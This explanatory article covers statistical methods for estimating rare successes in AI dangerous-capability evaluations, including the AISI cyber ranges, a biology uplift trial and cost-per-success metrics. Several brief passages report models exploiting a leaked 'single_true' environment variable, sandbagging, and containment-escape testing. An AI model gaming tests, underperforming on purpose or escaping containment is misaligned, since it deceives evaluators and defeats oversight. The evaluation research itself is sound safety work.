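Peng and colleagues warn that this comparison becomes unstable when the predicted success rate is near zero. In the five-step example, 100 failed runs would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 0.24% or zero. An evaluator could still compare the prediction with continuous runs of the first two steps, which the agent should complete 9% of the time. Good agreement would give some reassurance about the starting points, but not about the later steps or shortcuts.

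### Expert help

When an agent couldn't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turned to a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator generates N possible completions and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to them. A human expert goes down the list and selects the first completion that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. Choosing the i-th completion contributes this weight:

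weight = 1 / (i(i + 1))

The weight is 1/2 for the first completion, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The weights over all positions add up to 1, so they can work as a rough prior for where the first useful completion will appear. The estimated success probability is the product of the weights of all the expert's choices.

Højmark and colleagues tried this on the same ten tasks, with 16 completions at each step and three runs per task. The estimates were too low on every task and correlated only weakly with the true success rates. They left out runs that failed even with expert help, and this exclusion could only have raised the estimates.

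On the task of repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%. The weights alone account for this error, because the task has eight milestones and an expert who accepts the first completion at each one arrives at (1/2)⁸, or 0.39%.

Expert best-of-N resembles the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used, but with the wrong weights. When nearly every completion makes progress, the correct weight is close to 1, but the expert method never gives more than 1/2. If half of the completions make progress and their order is random, the weight averages about 0.31 instead of 0.5. If only one in 16 makes progress, the weight averages 1/17, close to the correct 1/16. The method therefore underweights easy steps the most, and long tasks usually have many of them.

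Adding ten trivial steps to a task would divide the estimate by at least 1,024 without making the task noticeably harder. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula could convert the amount of expert help into a reliable success rate, because an evaluator could pad an easy task until it seemed to need as much help as a hard one. The procedure can still uncover rare behaviour, so an evaluator might use it to find a route to a dangerous result and then use another method to measure how often the agent takes that route without help.

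### Copying promising runs

Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting methods that physicists and chemists use to simulate rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied this one to single answers from language models. It works as follows:

1. Start many answers at once and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
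2. Pause at intervals and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare result.
3. Copy answers in groups that have few, and drop some from groups that have many. Divide each group's total weight equally among the answers now in it.
4. When all the answers are finished, add up the weights of those that produced the rare result.

Unlike milestones, this method doesn't count an unpromising answer as a failure. It continues some answers from every group, so an answer that takes an unexpected route can still contribute to the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

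In practice, the noise matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would give a toxic continuation to one prompt, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. Weighted ensemble sampling was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling with the best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early on and a toxicity score later. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was even worse. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates across repeated experiments was larger than the probability being estimated.

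*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, that does not require milestones chosen in advance. The method sets a series of rising levels based on observed scores, then multiplies the chances of moving from each level to the next. It still needs a score that reflects progress.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that such a score is hard to obtain for agents because it has to be informative about both unfinished runs and runs that end in failure. Learning one from data requires examples of success, which the evaluator lacks. They instead use a form of importance sampling that alters the model's weights rather than its activations. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.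 Although agents motivated the work, the tests used short texts from two small language models, and some of the events were just the appearance of certain tokens.

Copying an agent mid-run also means copying its environment, including any files and programs it has changed. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) shows that this can be practical when the environment is a conversation with a simulated user. Branching from saved points uncovered more failures per token than starting every run from the beginning. The goal was to find failures, not to estimate their probability, which would require weighting each branch, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

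### A simulated network attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from AISI, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and reports that performance kept improving as the models used more computation.

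None of those models finished the attack, so they would all have scored zero if only completion counted. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps.

Completion alone would have been weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the two models were equally able and had three successes between them in ten attempts each, all three would belong to Mythos Preview about 10% of the time. The step counts add some evidence, but less than the averages of 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6 suggest. Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

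So the average of 16 showed that models were getting far into the attack, but evaluators couldn't have used it to predict that the next model would finish. Steps also differ in difficulty, so completing half of them doesn't mean a model has half the required ability or a 50% chance of success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10.

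A difficult step can also hide a model's ability on other parts of a task. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting the model after those sections, as the milestone method does, would have tested that ability directly. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

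AISI later built a harder simulation, Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it has no deliberately planted route. This makes it difficult to list the steps in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the simulation in every run it completed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

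Zero Energy also shows how a fixed list of steps can go wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake made it possible to bypass a stage AISI had meant to be necessary. If that stage had been a required milestone, a run that bypassed it and reached the goal would have counted as a failure.

### A laboratory trial near the floor

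Partial credit is also useful when the people using a model, rather than the model itself, have to complete the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. They randomly assigned 153 people to have access to either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, and the main outcome was whether they completed the three core ones.

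Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. Hong and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the main result, they therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that language models make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

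For the three core tasks together, a direct comparison of the groups gave a ratio between 0.24 and 2.62. The combined analysis, which also used the other results, narrowed this to between 0.69 and 2.35. This mostly ruled out language models being a serious hindrance, but it barely lowered the upper limit, which matters more for ruling out a dangerous amount of help.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The group with language models did better on 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another. If more people in one group start a task and both groups do equally well from then on, that group will be ahead at every step.

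The trial also shows that the placement of milestones matters. Before it began, Hong and colleagues chose one milestone for each task, but these came fairly late in the work, so they did little to separate people who had made substantial early progress from those who had made almost none. The smaller steps could separate these two groups.

### When the last step is the bottleneck

The group with language models did better on every step except the final completion of a molecular cloning task. Few people completed it, so this may be due to chance. But we would also expect this pattern if a model helped with everything except the hardest part, and partial credit would then make people or models seem closer to success than they are.

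Two invented models on a five-step task show how misleading a count of steps can be:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of the first four steps | 95% | 30% |
| Success rate on the last step | 0.1% | 30% |
| Average number of steps completed | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of completing the task | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Model C completes about eight times as many steps as model D, yet it is only a third as likely to finish.

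The milestone method would rank the two models correctly if the evaluator knew the success rate on the last step. But with 100 attempts at that step, model C would have a 90% chance of failing all of them. The estimate for the whole task would then be zero, with an upper bound of 2.4%, which is 30 times model C's true success rate and ten times model D's. The evaluator should therefore make most of the attempts at the last step. If they started from a completed fourth step, 3,000 attempts would produce about three successes, as many as about 3,700 attempts at the full task.

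Evaluators can show a bottleneck by reporting the success rate at each step among the runs that reached it, instead of only the average number of steps completed. For Mythos Preview, this would show whether the seven unfinished runs all stopped at the same point. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, likewise recommends repeated checkpoints to show whether an agent's progress continues, stalls or is lost.

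Model C's high step count is still a useful warning. A successor that passed the last step half the time and did no better on the others would have a 41% chance of completing the task, up from model C's 0.08%. The same improvement would raise model D's chance only from 0.24% to 0.4%. An evaluator who sees a record like model C's should test the last step separately in every new model.

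## When a rare success matters for a dangerous-capability decision

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving an item that represents a dangerous activity. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no successes 95% of the time, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts will succeed at least once 92% of the time. If the evaluator drops the item because the model always failed it, the suite loses an item that could have revealed the danger.

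The case for keeping such items in a danger assessment runs as follows:

1. A capability threshold concerns what an actor could obtain from the model in realistic use.
2. That actor can make many attempts.
3. The actor can recognise a success, or failures cost little.
4. The evaluators made far fewer attempts than the actor could.
5. So zero recorded successes do not rule the capability out.

The conclusion is only that the failures leave the question open. Other evidence may answer it, and the premises hold for only some threats.

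### Which actor, and which threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives "novices" meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a specified actor to a specified harm. The actor matters because the same model may add little for a beginner without a laboratory and a lot for a well-equipped team.

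After choosing an actor, evaluators can ask how often that actor could retry. The cyberattack threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes repeated attempts, and OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or cost of an attack.

Retries matter less for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An assistant that completes one task in 200 would waste more time than it saves, so the typical success rate is more relevant than the best result.

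### Cheap retries and costly failures

The value of a 0.5% success rate depends heavily on what happens after a failure. The table compares some invented settings.

| Setting | Chance of at least one usable success |
|---|---|
| 500 attempts, failures are harmless, successes are obvious | 92% |
| Up to 500 attempts, each failure has a 1% chance of ending the attack | 33% |
| Up to 500 attempts, each failure has a 5% chance of ending the attack | 9% |
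| One attempt every four weeks for two years | 12% |
| 500 attempts, successes look like failures, time to act on only ten results | 5% |

Many attacks on software resemble the first row. An exploit usually either works or doesn't, so the attacker can tell immediately. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes attackers who can try many systems, retry on each and face few consequences when they fail. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. CNA doesn't report how many attempts failed, but someone searching for flaws on this scale can tolerate many failures.

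The second and third rows are more like a state attacking one sensitive live system. Irregular points out that a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close the attacker's route in or have political consequences. A high chance of success within a few attempts then matters more than succeeding cheaply after hundreds.

Biology is often closer to the last two rows. A beginner with 500 laboratory protocols, of which two or three would work, can't tell which to try. OpenAI reasons similarly about its biological safeguards. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps.

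However, laboratory attempts aren't always slow and few. CSIS describes researchers who used genomic language models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. A success rate of around 5% was enough because the team could test many candidates and recognise the ones that worked. The team also had expert staff, specially trained models and a well-equipped laboratory, which a beginner would lack.

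Checking matters even more when a plan has several steps. If three steps each have a 0.5% chance of success and the actor can check only the final result, one full attempt in 8 million succeeds. If the actor can check each step and repeat it until it works, the plan takes an average of about 600 single-step attempts.

### How much effort evaluators put in

Published evaluations usually have far fewer than 500 attempts per item. OpenAI ran Astra five times on each vulnerability in ExploitBench and four times on each challenge in SRE-Bench, a software reverse-engineering test. *Cybench*, an online summary of Anthropic's results on a set of hacking challenges, lists 30 attempts per challenge for three earlier Claude models and 10 for Mythos Preview.

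According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the SRE-Bench challenges on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every challenge had the same success probability, Sol would have solved 96% within four attempts. Sol must therefore rarely or never solve many of the remaining challenges, but four attempts can't show how many of them it would solve within 500.

But the number of attempts is a crude measure of effort. In one of OpenAI's expert-led assessments, Astra searched for unknown flaws in a hardened browser, using up to 64 subagents. It produced its first working exploit after 29 hours, so the run would have counted as a failure under a 24-hour limit. A run like this contains many smaller tries, and ten such runs could involve more effort than 500 short ones. So evaluators should compare both their number of attempts and their total effort with the actor's.

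Two assessments of Astra appear to conflict. Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and Astra solved none of the seven in the hardest group, Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the observed capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Yet OpenAI's experts saw Astra build working exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Differences in effort may help explain the conflict. The targets may also have differed, but OpenAI withholds the product names, so this can't be checked. Either way, the seven failures would have been a poor basis for ruling out attacks on hardened systems.

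### Expected cost per success

Irregular proposes reporting a cost alongside the success rate:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

It gives two examples from its own challenges, which a leading model solved only rarely:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
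| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

A success rate of 1.7% can still matter, because many criminals could afford the $224 cost. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this manageable.

The expected cost is an average, so some attackers will pay more. If the true success rate on the first challenge is 1.7%, an attacker who spends $224 has about a 64% chance of at least one success. Reaching 95% takes around 175 attempts, or $667.

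Estimates based on few successes are also very uncertain. One success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Evaluators should report the number of successes and an interval along with the cost.

The cost also depends on when the evaluator stops a failing attempt. On the second challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while many failed attempts continue to the limit. If every success cost less than $10, an attacker who ended each attempt at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965.

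For challenges that a model never solves, Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is very different from failure after $2. If a model fails all n attempts and n is large, its success rate is at most about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the total spend. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore supports a lower bound of about $3,300, which may still be within an attacker's budget. Irregular's description of zero successes as a likely capability threshold is too strong when the evaluator has spent little.

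Irregular acknowledges other limits of cost estimates. A skilled attacker may have better tools than the evaluator, while a less skilled one may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's harness. Test environments often leave out the defenders that live systems have. Prices also change, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Reporting token counts as well as dollars would help readers update old figures.

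### The case against relying on a lone success

A model can pass an item without doing what the item was meant to test. On one ExploitBench item, Astra received the description and patch for a known flaw but failed to build a working exploit for that flaw. It then recalled a different flaw from a later year and used it to run its own code. Whether this should count as a success depends on the threshold. An attacker may not care which flaw works, but OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires exploits for previously unknown flaws.

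Leaked information is another problem. In a test of protein binding, the model was meant to find the one true binder among five candidates without knowing that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one from an environment variable whose name contained "single_true", so any success they had might have depended partly on the leak.

The final results on that test also show why a score of zero needs inspection. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Naming one candidate at random would score 20%, so Astra's zero probably reflects more than a lack of knowledge about protein binding. OpenAI has retired the test.

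The best response to a surprising success is to inspect it and try to repeat it. When Astra produced its browser exploit, experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version, so this success alone would have overstated what Astra had achieved. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the released version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

Repeating a success can mean running the same exploit again or asking the model to find one again. If the exploit works a second time, the success was real, even if the model finds such an exploit only once in 200 attempts. At that rate, ten more attempts would all fail about 95% of the time, so ten failures wouldn't refute the success. One reliable exploit may be enough for an attacker to compromise many systems.

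Even so, evaluators can't treat every nonzero success rate as dangerous. A language model gives almost any possible text some probability, so the chance of a harmful answer is rarely zero. If any nonzero rate counted as dangerous, no amount of testing could rule the danger out. False alarms can also halt development or add computation unnecessarily. For a model that reaches Critical in biology or AI self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin put the extra computation for OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced around Astra, at about 20%.

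A lone success can also fall short of what a threshold requires. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to exploits in "many" hardened systems. One way to reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. One success in 200 attempts at one item meets neither description.

However, a model can compromise many systems without doing so reliably. It might need 500 attempts on each one. OpenAI's wording specifies neither a success rate nor a number of attempts, so two evaluators could interpret it differently. OpenAI also published no success rate from the expert-led assessments of Astra.

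Evaluators also have options between ignoring a single success and declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on Astra because of a preliminary assessment, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations for their own evaluations.

### Setting the success rate in advance

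Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by deciding what would count as dangerous before they see the results. They would need to state how many attempts the actor could make, N, and what chance of at least one success would be unacceptable, P. These two numbers determine the success probability at the threshold:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)

For an actor with 500 attempts, this gives:

| Unacceptable chance of at least one success | Success probability at the threshold | Failures needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
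|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | about 14,200 |
| 50% | 0.14% | about 2,160 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 500 |

If the unacceptable chance is 50%, the evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many attempts as the actor, whatever the actor's budget. For an actor with only five attempts, 22 failures are enough, but for one with 500, the test would cost about $87,000 per item at $40 an attempt. A large developer could afford that for a few crucial items, but evaluators with less money would have to rely on other evidence, such as separate tests of the hardest steps.

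These figures hold if attempts are independent and the actor is no better than the evaluator at eliciting the model's capabilities. If the actor's tools could triple the success rate, the evaluator would need about three times as many failures to reach the same conclusion. A single item also covers only part of a threshold, so the evaluator must state how many different targets the actor would need to compromise.

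OpenAI's biology tests already have numerical thresholds, but these are average scores. For example, the indicative threshold on a set of 322 virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert. OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.60 for a test that involves predicting how mutations affect a protein, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

An average score is reasonable if a novice will act on one answer and can't tell whether it is right. Attackers can test exploits, so for those it makes more sense to count any success. ExploitBench gives full credit for a vulnerability if any of the five attempts achieves arbitrary code execution. But five is just the number in the benchmark's scoring rule, not an estimate of how many attempts an attacker could make.

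### Elicitation in current frameworks

The number of attempts is only one part of elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and that OpenAI plans to combine frequent, cheap tests with less frequent, more rigorous ones. For Astra, OpenAI tried several kinds of prompting and scaffolding but warned that further training, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal more capability.

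Refusals can make a large difference to a test score. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. Counting every refusal as a success raised the score to 90%. OpenAI uses the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, because Astra might not have been able to answer some of the questions it refused. For its tests of the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also runs a version of the model it calls helpful-only, to avoid measuring refusals instead of ability.

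A model could also deliberately underperform, so OpenAI's framework requires either elicitation that overcomes this or a conservative upper bound on the results.

If one-time elicitation gives a lower bound, a developer needs some margin before it can rule out a capability. OpenAI still rules out capabilities. In the first system card under the current version of its framework, it found o3 and o4-mini below High in all three categories. It also judged Astra below Critical in biology because the model reached none of the four indicative thresholds. On the protein test, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. That gap is more informative than a score of zero would be, but it supports ruling out the capability only if better elicitation couldn't close it.

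Developers also have to repeat the judgment as a model's use changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. Each stage gives more people, or the model itself, more opportunities to cause harm. OpenAI also runs continuous tests in which teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment. One success among thousands of attempts would matter in these tests, because a model that escaped once might not need to escape again.

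### Why a low success rate may rise

A rare success can be an early sign of reliable success in later models. The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who found that even tiny success rates rise steadily with model size. In the Rasch model, a success rate of 0.5% would rise to about 9% if ability rose by three units, and to 50% if it rose by 5.3 units.

Results from dangerous-capability suites are consistent with this. Irregular found that the average success rate on ten long attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Sol compromised one of the 22 targets in OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench, and Astra compromised ten. Mythos Preview also improved between versions on AISI's simulated company network. But these comparisons cover whole suites or a few attempts at one task, so they don't show an individual item going from one success in hundreds of attempts to reliable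 success.

Evaluators can't count on rare successes to warn them that a capability is coming. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on two METR tasks that its predecessor had always failed. With only about eight attempts per task, METR couldn't have seen whether the predecessor had a small chance of success. More attempts might have revealed occasional successes, but the predecessor may also have been unable to do the tasks at all.

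Better elicitation can raise a low success rate without a new model. An actor who can recognise good partial results can make a nearly hopeless plan feasible by selecting the best result at each step, as the three-step example showed. The virus designers did something similar when they filtered thousands of candidates by computer before testing nearly 300 in the laboratory.

Training can also make use of rare successes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and the behaviour that led to rewards is reinforced. Suppose each round includes 16 attempts at an item and only success earns a reward. If the success probability is 0.5%, about one round in 13 contains a success. If it is one in a million, only about one round in 60,000 does. A model that succeeds occasionally may therefore be much closer to reliable success than one that almost never does, even if both score zero in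 ten attempts.

There is less evidence about how far extra training raises success on dangerous items. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but this doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training because Astra, a general model, had already reached Critical. OpenAI's helpful-only models had mixed results in biology. One scored higher than Astra on predicting which cells a coronavirus could enter (0.45 compared with 0.42) but lower on the protein test (0.35 compared with 0.40). But making a model refuse less is different from training it to succeed at a task. A developer could test the effect of such training directly by training a copy of the model on similar, less dangerous items and then rerunning the items that the original rarely or never solved.
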